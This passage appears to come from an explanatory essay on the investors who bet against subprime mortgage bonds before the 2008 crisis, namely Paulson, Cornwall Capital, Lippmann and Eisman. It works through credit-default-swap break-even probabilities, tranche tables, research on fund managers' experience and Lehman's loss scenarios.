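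The trend line also didn't show when the market would return to it. A market can return to its trend without any fall in the prices people actually pay. If those prices had stayed flat while inflation ran at 2.5 percent, a 31 percent gap would have closed in about seven years. A reader of the economics site Econlib similarly objected that borrowers repay their debts in ordinary dollars, so the prices that matter are those not adjusted for inflation. This is a serious problem for a forecast of a crash, but it hardly affected Paulson's trade, which only needed prices to stop rising.

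### Practice, theory or statistics?

Pellegrini's trend line is best described as plain statistics. It is a formal model, but it contains almost no economic theory, and it did not come from the practical work of inspecting mortgages. It assumes that prices return to their old path without explaining why, and it leaves out credit, incomes, rents and building costs. Burry, by contrast, argued that prices had to turn because lenders would run out of ways to loosen their terms.

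The optimists were also relying on statistics. "Most people told us house prices never go down on a national level," Paulson told Zuckerman, and that had been very nearly true since 1975 for prices before inflation. Adjusted for inflation, prices had fallen twice over the same period and had also risen by an unprecedented amount. Robert Shiller's data, which showed real growth of less than 1 percent a year since 1890, also suggested that the recent rise was unusual. So the disagreement was partly about which statistic to use, and knowing how subprime loans worked would not have settled it.

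### From a price forecast to a trade

A correct forecast of house prices was worth little to someone who did not know what it implied for mortgage bonds. Writing at Econlib in 2013, the economist Bryan Caplan recalled telling friends from 2005 on that prices had reached a plateau. He thought he could have made a lot of money if he had understood the implications. He was probably right, at least about the lowest-rated tranches, although he was relying on memory rather than a published forecast. Similarly, according to Greenspun's review, the investment bank Merrill Lynch agreed to buy the subprime lender First Franklin for $1.3 billion while its own economists were predicting that house prices would fall by up to 5 percent.

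Evidence for the link between house prices and defaults was available. Greenspun, summarizing the book, points out that default rates were much higher in states where prices were flat than in states where they were still booming. Someone who compared the two groups could estimate what would happen to loans nationwide if the boom ended.

Paulson's team learned some of this from a mistake. At first they bought protection on bonds backed by mortgages from the early 2000s. Those borrowers had gained so much from rising house prices that they could easily refinance, so the bonds were fairly safe whatever happened next. Jeff Greene, a Californian property investor who copied the trade after Paulson described it to him, made the same mistake. A trend line cannot help an investor choose between bonds from different years, since it is the same for all of them.

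The team then tracked tens of thousands of individual mortgages and found that lenders were having more trouble collecting. In January 2006 the subprime lender Ameriquest agreed to pay $325 million to settle an investigation into its lending practices, which convinced Paulson that the problem was widespread. He decided to start a fund that would bet only against risky mortgages.

After Paulson's fund opened, Josh Birnbaum, a trader at Goldman Sachs, visited his office and said that he and his clients wanted to take the other side of Paulson's bets against mortgage bonds. "We've done the work and we don't see them taking losses," he said of the bonds. After Birnbaum left, Paulson told his own trader to keep buying protection on them.

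Paulson has not always explained the bet in the same way. In *Statement of John Paulson*, his testimony to Congress, Paulson (2008) mentions weak underwriting, excessive borrowing by financial firms and mispriced credit risk as his concerns in 2005, but not a house-price forecast. Foote and colleagues rely on accounts in which he and Pellegrini attributed the bet to house prices. The two explanations are compatible, since loose lending made the bonds fragile and the trend line in house prices suggested that they would soon be tested. But selective quotation can make Paulson an example of either pure practice or pure statistics.

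### The break-even probability

The low cost of the bet attracted Paulson most. In a 2022 Bloomberg interview, *John Paulson on Frothy US Housing Market*, he explained it as a short sale. An investor sells a BBB bond short for $100, pays the 6 percent interest on it and puts the $100 into government bonds paying 5 percent, so the position costs $1 a year. Over two or three years the investor risks $2 or $3, and makes up to $100 if the bond defaults.

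The same reasoning works for a credit default swap. Let the premium be *s* a year for *T* years, let *p* be the probability that the bond fails, and let *L* be the share of the insured amount that the seller then pays. The buyer expects to receive *p* × *L* and to pay about *s* × *T*. These are equal when

*p* = *sT* / *L*

The break-even probability is 7.5 percent with a premium of 2.5 percent a year for three years and a full payout. It rises to 13.6 percent if the bond loses only 55 percent of its principal.

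The formula is rough because the buyer stops paying premiums once the bond has failed, and because money received later is worth less than money received now. If the risk of failure is the same at every moment, the exact break-even probability is 1 − e^(−*sT*/*L*), or 7.2 percent in the example. Discounting then makes no difference, because it reduces the premiums and the payout in the same proportion. But mortgage bonds tend to fail late. If the bond can fail only at the end of the third year, the buyer pays every premium first, and at an interest rate of 5 percent the break-even probability is 8.1 percent. The chance that the seller cannot pay matters at least as much. If that chance is one in five, the formula's 7.5 percent rises to 9.4 percent.

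Paulson attached to his testimony the details of one mortgage bond deal, ACE 2006-HE1, with a pool of about $2.5 billion. The margin that each tranche paid over LIBOR is a reasonable stand-in for the swap premium, since both are payment for bearing the same risk. Leaving aside surplus interest, the figures are these:

| Tranche | Starts to lose when pool loses | Wiped out when pool loses | Yearly margin | Break-even probability, three years |
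|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 16.2% | 19.9% | 0.29% | 0.9% |
| A | 10.3% | 12.1% | 0.48% | 1.4% |
| BBB | 5.6% | 7.0% | 1.35% | 4.1% |
| BBB-minus | 4.5% | 5.6% | 2.45% | 7.4% |
| BB-plus | 3.3% | 4.5% | 5.50% | 16.5% |

These probabilities are low enough that even a fairly optimistic forecaster should have bought protection. Besides the 5 percent for "meltdown", the Lehman Brothers analysts gave flat prices a probability of 15 percent, according to Econlib's quotation from Foote and colleagues. On their figures, the BBB-minus tranche had about a 20 percent chance of failing, and three years of protection was worth buying if that chance was above 7.4 percent. With five years of premiums, the threshold would have been about 12 percent.

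Lehman's analysts were recommending the other side of the trade. Another Econlib reader noticed that their probabilities were all round numbers and doubted that anybody took them seriously, which may be right. But if the numbers are taken at face value, an investor could have justified the most profitable trade of the crisis without believing that house prices would probably fall. It was enough to take a conditional forecast like Lehman's, multiply it by a small probability, and compare the result with a price.

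### Fifteen billion dollars

The fund opened in the summer of 2006 with $147 million. Institutional Investor's 2006 report *There's no hedge bet like home* puts the bet at $1.8 billion. At the BBB-minus margin in the table, protection on that amount would cost $44 million a year, or 30 percent of the fund's money. The fund lost money at some point in its early months, and when a friend asked Paulson whether he would cut his losses, he replied that he was adding to the bet.

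Paulson's bet paid off sooner than Burry's. His older fund finished 2006 up about 20 percent. In February 2007, when New Century announced a quarterly loss, the ABX fell into the 60s and Paulson's two mortgage funds gained more than 60 percent in a month. By autumn the index was in the 20s. The older fund rose 590 percent in 2007 and the newer one 350 percent, so someone who had invested in the older fund when it opened had about eight times the original stake.

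Across all its funds, the firm made $15 billion that year, and Paulson's own share was between $3 billion and $4 billion. He had bet against more than $25 billion of mortgage securities, including about $5 billion of CDOs, and the bets against CDOs made more than $4 billion of the profit. Despite the size of his positions, he found buyers among banks that had lost money on mortgage bonds and were desperate for protection.

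Paulson also wanted more to bet against than the market offered. He asked several banks to create CDOs for that purpose, according to press reports collected in American Bridge's *John Paulson On The Housing Bubble* (2024), a file compiled by a Democratic campaign group. Naked Capitalism's *Paulson Denies Culpability in Crisis, Yet Even Bear Turned Down His Deals* (2011) reports that Bear Stearns refused. Goldman Sachs agreed and in April 2007 sold a synthetic CDO called Abacus 2007-AC1. Three years later the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Goldman for misleading the buyers. Goldman had told them that an independent manager had chosen the underlying bonds, but not that Paulson's firm had helped to choose them and was betting against them. According to the complaint, the firm favoured pools with many adjustable-rate loans, low credit scores and homes in states such as Arizona,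 California, Florida and Nevada, where prices had recently soared. Goldman paid $550 million to settle and conceded that its marketing material had been incomplete. The SEC did not charge Paulson or his firm. Paulson told Bloomberg that the banks he traded with "knew exactly what they were buying from us", which may be true but does not address what the Abacus investors knew.

### Cornwall Capital

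Jamie Mai and Charlie Ledley started Cornwall with $110,000 in a brokerage account. In Lewis's *The Big Short* they work from a shed in Berkeley, California, but Jack Schwager, who interviewed Mai for *Hedge Fund Market Wizards*, found the reality more ordinary. In an extract published by O'Reilly, he explains that Cornwall began as a family office to diversify the money of Mai's father, who ran a well-known private equity firm. Ben Hockett, a trader with derivatives experience, joined in 2005.

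The partners at Cornwall Capital looked for underpriced options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a set date. The standard formula for pricing options assumes prices move in many small, random steps, which makes a very large move almost impossible. Mai and Ledley thought large moves happened far more often than the formula implied, especially when a company's fate depended on a single question.

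Their first success, as Lewis tells it, was with the lender Capital One in 2003. Its shares had collapsed to about $30 after it disclosed a dispute with regulators. The partners reasoned that the shares were worth perhaps $60 if the company was honest and nothing if it was not. An option to buy at $40 cost a little over $3 and would be worth $20 if the shares reached $60, so buying it would make money on average if the chance of that was above about 16 percent. They thought the chance was much higher. They put in $26,000 and ended up with $526,000.

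By early 2006 Cornwall had $30 million, according to Shortform. It was still too small to trade credit default swaps with the big banks. Deutsche Bank usually required $2 billion in capital, but Hockett used his connections to get the firm an agreement, according to LitCharts.

Burry had bought protection on BBB tranches of mortgage bonds. Cornwall bought protection on the AA tranches of CDOs, for only about half a percent of the insured amount a year. Over three years, the trade would break even if the probability of a full payout was about 1.5 percent.

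The partners suspected that these AA tranches were no safer than the BBB bonds inside the CDOs, and a calculation using figures from Paulson's testimony supports this. In the typical CDO he described, the AA tranche starts to lose money when the CDO has lost 13 percent of its value, and is wiped out at 25 percent. Suppose the CDO holds all three BBB tranches of many pools like ACE 2006-HE1, and all the pools lose the same share of their principal. The BBB-minus tranches make up about a quarter of the CDO. Once the pools have lost about 5.5 percent, the BBB-minus tranches are almost entirely gone, and so is the CDO's AA tranche.

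If the pools failed together, the two bets would pay at almost the same moment, and one cost a fifth as much as the other. The difference in price was justified only if BBB tranches tended to fail separately. Cornwall was therefore betting against the assumption of low default correlation as much as against house prices.

Lewis writes that Cornwall eventually held $205 million of this protection, which cost about $1 million a year at half a percent, and sold it in August 2007 for about $80 million. The 7 Circles' *Jamie Mai*, a summary of Schwager's interview, also puts the return at 80 times the premium. Other figures are less reliable. Shortform's *Charlie Ledley and Jamie Mai* says the pair turned $110,000 into $80 million, but the $110,000 was the firm's starting capital and the $80 million came from a trade it made three years later. LittleSis' *Charles Ledley* says $15 million became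 $120 million.

Cornwall sold its insurance without waiting for the tranches to fail. It received roughly 39 cents per insured dollar because by then the banks also thought failure was likely.

### What a winning bet reveals about a forecast

In a 2013 paper, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, distinguish binary prediction from true exposure, which people often confuse. A binary prediction is about whether something will happen, and it is either right or wrong. Exposure is what a person gains or loses, which also depends on how large the event is, so someone can be good at predicting events but bad at managing exposure, or the reverse.

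Suppose an investor makes twenty unrelated bets like Cornwall's, each costing $1.50 and paying $100 if an event with a 5 percent chance happens. On average, one bet pays, so the investor spends $30 and receives $100. A forecaster who predicts that none of the events will happen is right nineteen times on average, a much better record than the investor's, but misses the $70 profit. Similarly, someone who sells protection against such events can be right for years and still be ruined by one of them.

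A swap on a thin tranche is closer to a binary bet than most investments, since the tranche goes from unharmed to worthless over about one percentage point of pool losses. But the break-even probability of failure depends on the premium, and buying protection shows only that a buyer seeking profit thought failure was more likely than that. The break-even probability was about 1.5 percent for Cornwall and about 7.5 percent for someone buying BBB-minus protection. An investor who thought a crash was 10 percent likely and one who thought it 90 percent likely could have bought the same swap on the same day, and both would have been paid.

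The size of each bet is better evidence of how likely the investors thought mortgage securities were to fail. Cornwall spent about 3 percent of its capital a year on premiums, which suits a long shot. Paulson's fund was committed to spending roughly 30 percent, which would be reckless for anyone who did not think failure was likely. This evidence is not conclusive, because pension funds and endowments used the fund to offset losses elsewhere and might have bought protection at a merely fair price. Paulson's firm also kept 20 percent of the profits while its clients bore most of the losses. That arrangement makes long shots more attractive to a manager, although Paulson had his own money in the funds too.

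The winning bets are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they might seem. Burry, Paulson and Cornwall all profited from the same fall in house prices, so their successes amount to one correct forecast, not three. Books about the crash also focus on the winners, though Zuckerman mentions investors who had studied housing closely, bet against it years earlier and given up after painful losses. Greenspun adds that Paulson and Pellegrini had each spent about 25 years on Wall Street without a comparable success, and that among thousands of money managers a few will be right by chance. This is a reasonable objection to treating Paulson as a proven forecaster, but it applies less to Pellegrini's chart, which gave a reason and a number before the crash.

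Cornwall's wider record is better evidence of skill than its mortgage trade. The firm returned 40 percent a year after fees over nine years, from many different bets, and Schwager gave its partners more credit for skill than Lewis had. But the skill was in finding cheap options, which did not require Mai and Ledley to be unusually good at predicting the housing market, and the firm's returns are not evidence that they were.

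Investors' actions outside their funds can be just as misleading about their beliefs. Cheng and colleagues inferred the beliefs of Wall Street managers from the houses they bought. Gandel (2013), in *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash*, called that premise flimsy and noted that Paulson had bought expensive homes in 2004 and 2006.

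## Greg Lippmann and Steve Eisman, specialists who bet against subprime

Greg Lippmann and Steve Eisman knew the subprime business before they bet against it, unlike Burry, Paulson and the partners at Cornwall, who came from other kinds of investing. Lippmann ran the desks at Deutsche Bank that traded mortgage bonds and CDOs, and Eisman had covered subprime lenders as a stock analyst in the 1990s. They are the best examples in support of the view that knowing a market well helps a person foresee its collapse.

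*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate's investigations subcommittee, quotes Lippmann's emails from 2005 to 2007 and what he told its staff in 2010. Morain's *Memorandum for the Record* (2010) contains notes from Eisman's interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Both men gave these interviews after their bets had paid off, so Lippmann's emails and his presentation to clients deserve more weight.

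### Defaults and local house prices

In the autumn of 2005, Lippmann asked his superiors to let him bet against mortgage bonds with the bank's own money. His main evidence came from Eugene Xu, a quantitative analyst at the bank, who had compared subprime defaults in different parts of the country. Xu found that 7 percent of the loans had defaulted where house prices had risen by about 13 percent a year, compared with 28 percent where prices had risen by about 4 percent a year. Defaults could therefore reach 28 percent even while house prices were still rising.

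Lippmann's presentation to clients dates from September 2005. An updated version, Deutsche Bank's *Shorting Home Equity Mezzanine Tranches* (2007), also shows how much lenders lost on each default. They lost little where prices had soared, because a borrower in trouble could sell the house for more than the debt. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough loss for a whole pool:

| | Prices rising about 4% a year | Prices rising about 13% a year |
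|---|---|---|
| Share of loans that default | 28% | 7% |
| Share of each defaulted loan lost | 35% | 2% |
| Loss on the pool | 9.8% | 0.14% |

Defaults were four times as common in the slow areas, but the loss on the pool was seventy times as large. Deutsche Bank projected that if house prices rose by 4 percent a year, a typical pool would lose close to 10 percent, enough to wipe out most BBB-minus tranches. If prices stayed flat, it expected losses in the high teens, enough to wipe out almost all BBB tranches too. Lippmann's bet would therefore pay off if house prices simply stopped rising, and bets against the weakest tranches would pay off even if prices only rose more slowly.

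The estimate for flat prices was less reliable than the one for slow growth. Even in the slowest quarter of metropolitan areas, prices had risen by at least 2 percent a year, so the bank had to extrapolate. Its estimate may have been too high, since the Lehman analysts' estimate for flat prices was much lower. But even the loss they expected would have destroyed the BBB tranches, so the difference would not have changed the trade.

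The presentation compares states to test whether job losses, rather than slow growth in house prices, could explain the defaults. Slow price growth might have been a sign of a weak local economy, since the slow areas included old industrial cities such as Youngstown and Cleveland. Rhode Island and Indiana both had average unemployment of about 5.1 percent from 2001 to 2005. House prices rose by 14.2 percent a year in Rhode Island, where the default rate was 5.7 percent, and by 3.2 percent a year in Indiana, where it was 28.7 percent. California had above-average unemployment and one of the lowest default rates in the country.

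### The pitch to clients

Lippmann advised clients to buy swaps on BBB and BBB-minus tranches. In 2005 he told them that more than half of all subprime loans were in metropolitan areas where prices had risen by at least 10 percent a year for five years. By 2007 the figure was nearly 60 percent, measured over six years. Recent subprime loans had therefore performed well largely because they were in places where almost any loan would have done well. If price growth in those places slowed to 4 percent, most subprime loans would start to perform like those in Indiana.

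Lippmann also argued that the loans were getting riskier. Interest-only loans grew from almost none of new subprime lending in 2002 to about 30 percent in 2005. The share of adjustable-rate borrowers with a second mortgage that did not appear in the pool rose from 12 percent in early 2004 to 34 percent in the third quarter of 2005.

In 2005 he also warned that borrowers with nearly $440 billion of subprime loans would face higher payments within three years, and by 2007 the figure was $783 billion. The presentation gives the example of a household whose monthly payment rises from $1,250 to $1,932. The argument from rising payments was the weakest part of the pitch, because missed payments on 2/28 loans did not jump when the rates did. The presentation also cites a mortgage servicer's estimate that about half of the borrowers who failed to refinance before their rates rose would eventually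 default. That estimate supports the case better because it makes the ability to refinance the main issue.

Two precedents in the 2007 version show how remembering earlier losses could help a specialist. Guardian, a savings and loan company, issued mortgage bonds in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its pools from June 1988 lost 1.4 percent, but those from September 1990 lost 19.3 percent. The second precedent, bonds backed by loans on manufactured (factory-built) homes, showed that a whole class of BBB bonds could fail together. By October 2006, all of the bonds from 2000 that were originally rated BBB had lost their entire principal, as had 85 percent of those originally rated A.

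The presentation then shows when the swaps would pay. In a typical 2005 deal, the BBB-minus tranche would start to lose money when the pool had lost 7.2 percent and would be worthless at 9.1 percent. These thresholds depended on how quickly borrowers repaid. If they repaid 30 percent faster than expected, the trust would collect less surplus interest and the tranche would be worthless at 7.6 percent. If they repaid 30 percent more slowly, it would not be worthless until 12.1 percent, but slow repayment usually meant that borrowers could not refinance, so losses would be higher.

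At a premium of 2.5 percent a year, a client would lose 5 to 10 percent of the insured amount over two to four years if the bond performed well. Lippmann's "reasonable worst case" was six years of premiums, or 15 percent. If pool losses went above 9 percent, the client would collect between half and all of the insured amount. Lippmann put the payoff at 8 to 1 in 2005 and between 6 and 10 to 1 in 2007. At 8 to 1, the bet breaks even if the chance of winning is one in nine, or about 11 percent.

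### What Deutsche Bank did meanwhile

Lippmann's superiors mostly thought he was wrong, and Rajeev Misra, the head of credit trading, expected mortgage securities to keep gaining value. They still let him bet $1 billion in November 2005. The position grew to $2 billion during 2006 and to between $4 billion and $5 billion by early 2007. Premiums cost $20 million in 2006, and management told Lippmann to cover this by arranging the same bet for clients, which would also show that other investors agreed with him. By his account, those trades brought in about $200 million that year.

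The rest of the bank went on buying, packaging and selling mortgages. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, Deutsche Bank turned more than 400,000 subprime and Alt-A loans into bonds in 2006 and 2007. Alt-A loans ranked between subprime and the safest loans in risk and often had incomplete documents. In 2007 the bank held mortgage securities with a face value of $128 billion and a market value of more than $25 billion. Its executives discussed this exposure in London early that year and left every position as it was. Lippmann recalled being the only person there who wanted a larger bet against the market.

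Deutsche Bank also kept selling CDOs. Gemstone 7, a $1.1 billion CDO from March 2007, drew nearly a third of its assets from three lenders with poor reputations, Fremont, Long Beach and New Century. Lippmann's desk helped review the assets and did not object, although he was calling some of the same bonds "crap" and "pigs" in his emails. Eight outside investors bought about $700 million of Gemstone 7, and by July 2008 the rating agencies had cut every tranche to junk. Lippmann told the subcommittee that he often used such language as a negotiating tactic. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* points out that in several of these emails he was advising clients or colleagues and had no price to negotiate.

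Lippmann's bet earned about $1.5 billion, which offset about a quarter of Deutsche Bank's other losses on mortgage investments and left it with a net loss of about $4.5 billion. The bank had a correct forecast, the data behind it and a trader who argued for it at the highest level, but it did not change its main position before the summer of 2007.

### Why most clients refused

Lewis estimates in *The Big Short* that about a hundred investors bought swaps on subprime bonds and that at most twenty bet outright against the market, out of more than 13,000 hedge funds. Lippmann had some success, as the $200 million shows, but he mostly failed with large institutions. In early 2006 he spent about 200 hours trying to persuade AIG to bet against mortgage bonds. AIG refused, but it stopped selling protection on them, and Lippmann claimed part of the credit.

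A client could accept all of Xu's figures and still turn down the trade. The figures were a conditional forecast, and they looked reassuring to anyone who expected house prices to keep rising by 10 percent a year, because at that rate lenders lost only about 5 percent of each defaulted loan. To make the trade, a client also had to believe that the boom would slow down, and in 2005 Lippmann had much less evidence for that. The 2007 version has a trend line through the government's house-price index, which is probably the index Pellegrini used, and puts prices 15 percent above the trend. Prices would have had to fall by only 13 percent to return to that line, compared with 40 percent in Pellegrini's analysis. The difference shows how much such a forecast depends on how the analyst draws the line.

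Many clients also distrusted Lippmann himself. Lewis describes Eisman's partners wondering why a trader at a large bank would want to share such a good bet. He did have a motive, since he needed their fees to pay for his own position. Clients could not easily distinguish this from the more familiar motive of a bank getting rid of a bad investment.

The trade also suited few institutions. In a January 2007 email, Pellegrini wrote that pension funds and similar investors had neither the tools nor the "institutional framework" to act before the losses appeared. Those who looked only at results had little reason to worry. When a trader asked Lippmann that month why the CDO market had not collapsed, he answered in part, "never has one blown up yet". Eisman recalled that many analysts explained away early missed payments with a "burnout" theory that the weak borrowers would drop out first and the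 rest of the pool would be fine.

### What Eisman and Daniel learned in the 1990s

Eisman covered subprime lenders at the brokerage Oppenheimer, where Vincent Daniel, a trained accountant, worked for him. The lenders used gain-on-sale accounting. When a lender sold loans to a trust, it immediately reported as profit the surplus interest it expected to receive over the life of the loans. Suppose it sold $100 million of loans with a surplus of 3 percent a year and assumed they would last four years. Ignoring discounting and defaults, it could report a profit of $12 million. If the borrowers repaid after two years, the lender would receive only $6 million and have to write off the rest.

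The reported profits therefore depended on guesses about how long the loans would last and how many would go bad. The lenders' accounts did not give enough detail to check those guesses. Eisman told the commission that he paid $10,000 for access to a Moody's database on the loans, and that the repayment rates it showed were high enough to force "massive write-offs".

In Lewis's account, Daniel worked through this data and was puzzled by the loans on manufactured homes. Such homes lose value like cars, so their owners could not easily refinance, yet they seemed to be repaying very quickly. Daniel realized that many of these repayments were defaults. The lender had repossessed the home and recovered part of the debt, but the data counted the loan as repaid, so someone who knew only the standard meaning of "prepayment" would have mistaken these defaults for a good sign.

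The subprime industry collapsed, but Eisman overstated the damage when he said that all the first-generation lenders except New Century were bankrupt by 1998. Green Tree and The Money Store found buyers that year. Eisman thought the survivors and newcomers learned to sell their loans to Wall Street and pass on the risk, rather than to lend more carefully.

### The same mistake in the ratings

In the 2000s, Eisman saw the rating agencies making similar errors about repayment. He told Morain and her colleagues that the agencies' models predicted 40 to 50 percent of borrowers with adjustable rates would refinance, but 80 to 90 percent did. Those who did not refinance were also much worse credit risks than the models assumed.

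These errors partly cancel out. Suppose a model predicts that 55 of every 100 borrowers will stay, but only 15 do, and the loss on each is five times the forecast. Total losses are then about a third higher than predicted, which is bad but not catastrophic. Eisman was more worried about what would happen if refinancing stopped. He also thought refinancing had made lenders careless. Losses from 2002 to 2005 were lower than expected because borrowers could always get another loan, and lenders took the low losses as a reason to relax their standards.

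This is close to Gorton's explanation of the 2/28 loan, and Eisman reached it by studying lenders that had failed. From this he could tell that low losses were a poor guide to loan quality, but not when house prices would start to fall. Eisman joined the hedge fund FrontPoint in 2004. According to Lewis, he first bet against the shares of subprime lenders, which was expensive because short-sellers have to pay the dividends. He met Lippmann in the spring of 2006 but did not buy his first swaps until October, when house prices were already falling.

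Eisman chose his bonds carefully, looking for pools with many borrowers whose incomes were undocumented and many homes in California and Florida. By Xu's figures, those two states were the most exposed to a slowdown, but they had some of the lowest past default rates, so the pools would have looked safe to an investor who judged them by past losses. Eisman also noticed that protection on Washington Mutual's own bonds cost half as much as protection on those of Long Beach, a subprime lender that Washington Mutual owned, although he thought the loans were equally bad.

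Eisman knew less about who was buying the bonds. When he asked Lippmann who was on the other side of the trade, Lippmann said "Düsseldorf", meaning naive German banks. Eisman said he did not understand that CDOs were the main buyers until after a dinner in Las Vegas in January 2007 with Wing Chau, a CDO manager. Lewis presents the dinner as a turning point, after which Eisman wanted to bet against anything Chau bought. In the interview, Eisman said he had done no deals with Chau and did not remember whether CDO managers had been involved in his trades.

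One of his later trades shows why it is risky to infer knowledge from profit. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs offered him protection on a CDO of commercial mortgages, a market he had never traded. He haggled over the price and bought $30 million of protection, which proved highly profitable. He asked Goldman to explain the trade only when it was already gaining, because, he said, he and his colleagues did not really understand it.

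### Experience or statistics?

Both forecasts relied on statistics. Xu compared default rates across regions, and Daniel calculated repayment rates from a database. Neither forecast needed much economic theory, and Eisman told the commission that no academic writing on leverage was worthwhile. Lippmann told the subcommittee that his view depended mainly on house prices, not loan quality. His presentation likewise describes the risk in subprime bonds as "a macroeconomic risk" and treats differences between deals as mattering only slightly.

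Lippmann's emails complicate this, because they are full of opinions about particular lenders, and in March 2007 he wrote that house-price growth was "far less relevant than these bulls think". He may have changed his mind as borrowers began to default within months of taking out their loans, or he may have simplified his reasons afterwards. Either way, his knowledge of lenders seems to have helped him more in choosing bonds than in forecasting the crash.

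Experience affected which statistics the two men trusted. Daniel knew to ask what a fast repayment really was, and Lippmann knew of a case, in manufactured-housing bonds, where supposedly separate BBB tranches had failed together. A statistician new to the field could have run Xu's comparison, but might not have known that a pool loss of 10 percent was the number that mattered. Specialists had an advantage here, though other people with the same background bought the bonds and lost heavily.

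### Seasoned and inexperienced fund managers

We cannot tell from two successful specialists whether experience generally helped. Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam (2016) tested this on American mutual funds in *Who neglects risk?*; the figures here are from their 2015 draft of the same title. They used the holdings of 987 bond funds and mixed stock-and-bond funds from 2003 to 2010 to measure the share of each fund's bond portfolio in CDOs and in bonds backed by subprime or Alt-A mortgages. They counted a manager's experience from the first year he or she ran a fund, and split the funds at the median experience at the end of 2004. Fixing the date prevented funds from distorting the result by hiring younger managers during the boom to buy these bonds.

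In 2003 seasoned and inexperienced managers both held about 3 percent of their portfolios in the risky securities. By 2007 seasoned managers held 4.5 percent and inexperienced ones 8.5 percent. The gap was still 3.4 percentage points after the economists controlled for fund type, fund size and other differences. Inexperienced managers also bought lower-rated tranches, and during the crisis they sold more and suffered larger write-downs.

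Whether managers had run a fund in 1998 mattered more than how many years of experience they had, and it accounted for most of the difference. In that year Russia defaulted on its debt, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and bonds became hard to trade. Only 31 percent of the managers active in 2007 had run a fund then. Among those who had, the ones who avoided bad results in 1998 later bought more of the risky securities. Inexperienced managers also bought more if they worked in a city where house prices had soared, but experienced managers did not.

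This supports the value of experience, though not quite the kind that Lippmann and Eisman had. Fund managers learned little about subprime loans from the 1998 crisis. They seem to have learned that calm markets can fall suddenly, a lesson that was strongest for those who had lost money. Chernenko and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether these managers expected larger losses or had become more averse to risk.

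The managers who worked through 1998 were also not a random group, and cautious people may last longer in the job. The economists reply that this would not explain why past losses mattered among managers who had all been through 1998. That answers part of the objection, but managers who lost money that year may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The economists found no sign that inexperienced managers had stronger incentives to take risks, since investors rewarded good returns about equally in both groups.

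The study provides less evidence about the tranches that the short-sellers bet against, because most of the inexperienced managers' extra holdings were AAA bonds. Chernenko notes in *The Front Men of Wall Street* that CDOs bought most of the lower-rated mortgage tranches. Buying less is also not the same as predicting a crash, and the seasoned managers still increased their holdings by half between 2003 and 2007.

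## The loss models of banks and rating agencies

The banks that sold mortgage bonds and the agencies that rated them used formal models to forecast losses. Mortgage analysts estimated how much a pool of home loans would lose. CDO analysts, usually in a separate department, estimated how many of the bonds inside a CDO would fail together. Both groups expected much smaller losses than investors suffered, but they made their errors at different steps.

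### Lehman's five scenarios

Lehman Brothers' August 2005 forecast for a pool of new subprime loans is the clearest example of the mortgage analysts' work. The table gives all five scenarios from Foote and colleagues, and the last column shows each scenario's probability multiplied by its loss.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Pool loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
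| (no name) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | 1.7% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | 0.9% |

The expected loss is 6.0 percent, which looked fairly normal because earlier subprime pools had typically lost between 1 and 6 percent. But an average is a poor guide to the risk of a thin tranche. The weakest BBB tranche typically began to lose money at 9 percent, well above the expected loss, yet it still fails in the last two scenarios, which together have a 20 percent chance of occurring.

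Suppose another analyst accepts every loss in the table but gives the two boom scenarios a probability of 5 percent each and the other three 30 percent each. The expected loss rises to 10.4 percent, and the tranche's chance of failing rises to 60 percent.

Lehman's expected loss was 16 percentage points below the later estimate of about 22 percent. The analysts' table showed a loss of 17.1 percent if prices fell by 5 percent a year, so their price forecast accounts for at least 11 of those 16 points.

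The remaining 5 points are weak evidence against the loss model, because prices fell further than the meltdown scenario assumed. That scenario had prices falling 5 percent a year for three years, or 14 percent in total. Between the flat and meltdown scenarios, each extra point of yearly decline adds 1.2 points to the loss. If the same rate applies to steeper declines, a 22 percent loss corresponds to a fall of about 9 percent a year, or 25 percent over three years. The Case-Shiller index fell roughly 30 percent between 2006 and mid-2009, so extrapolating from the table with that index would have slightly overestimated the losses. The comparison is rough, since the government's index fell much less.

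Other banks made similar forecasts. JPMorgan's analysts compared losses on 2003 loans across metropolitan areas, much as Eugene Xu did at Deutsche Bank. Foote and colleagues call the resulting predictions remarkably accurate. UBS gave a presentation in September 2005 subtitled "It's (Almost) All About Home Prices".

The price forecasts did not improve even after prices had started to fall. In January 2007 JPMorgan's analysts reported "continuing declines with stronger stabilization signs". In September they thought prices were near the bottom. The title of their November report began with "UGLY!", because prices had fallen at double-digit rates in August and September.

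Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, was bewildered that experts could correctly predict what would happen to the bonds for a given path of house prices, which he considered the hard question, but get the path itself wrong, which he considered the easy one. A reader replied that predicting the path is harder because it depends on events that nobody can know yet, while calculating the losses for a given path is a modelling exercise. The reader is probably right, and economists disagreed about house prices too. But an analyst who cannot forecast prices should spread the probabilities across a wide range of outcomes, and Lehman's analysts gave 80 percent to scenarios in which prices kept rising by at least 5 percent a year.

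### Forecasting a fall that had not happened

The mortgage analysts had no recent data on a national fall in house prices. They could still estimate its effects because they modelled each loan separately. A typical model predicted default from the borrower's credit score, debts relative to income, interest rate and equity, which is the value of the house minus the mortgage debt. Analysts could work out the current equity from the down payment, the repayments since and the change in house prices.

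Suppose a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and later loses an income. If the house has gained 10 percent, the family can sell it for $220,000 and repay the loan. If it has lost 10 percent, a sale raises only $180,000, and the family will probably default. An analyst can use data from regional slumps to estimate how often borrowers in this position default, then cut the value of every house in the pool by 10 percent and recalculate expected defaults. These rise across the whole pool at once, so the model produces a correlation between the loans without the analyst having to assume one.

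Foote and colleagues call this method structural because it models how borrowers' decisions change with economic conditions. It uses simple economic theory, which let the analysts say something useful about an event outside their data. The CDO analysts used much less theory and did far worse, which counts against the popular view that the forecasts failed because they relied on theory.

### When lenders change their behaviour

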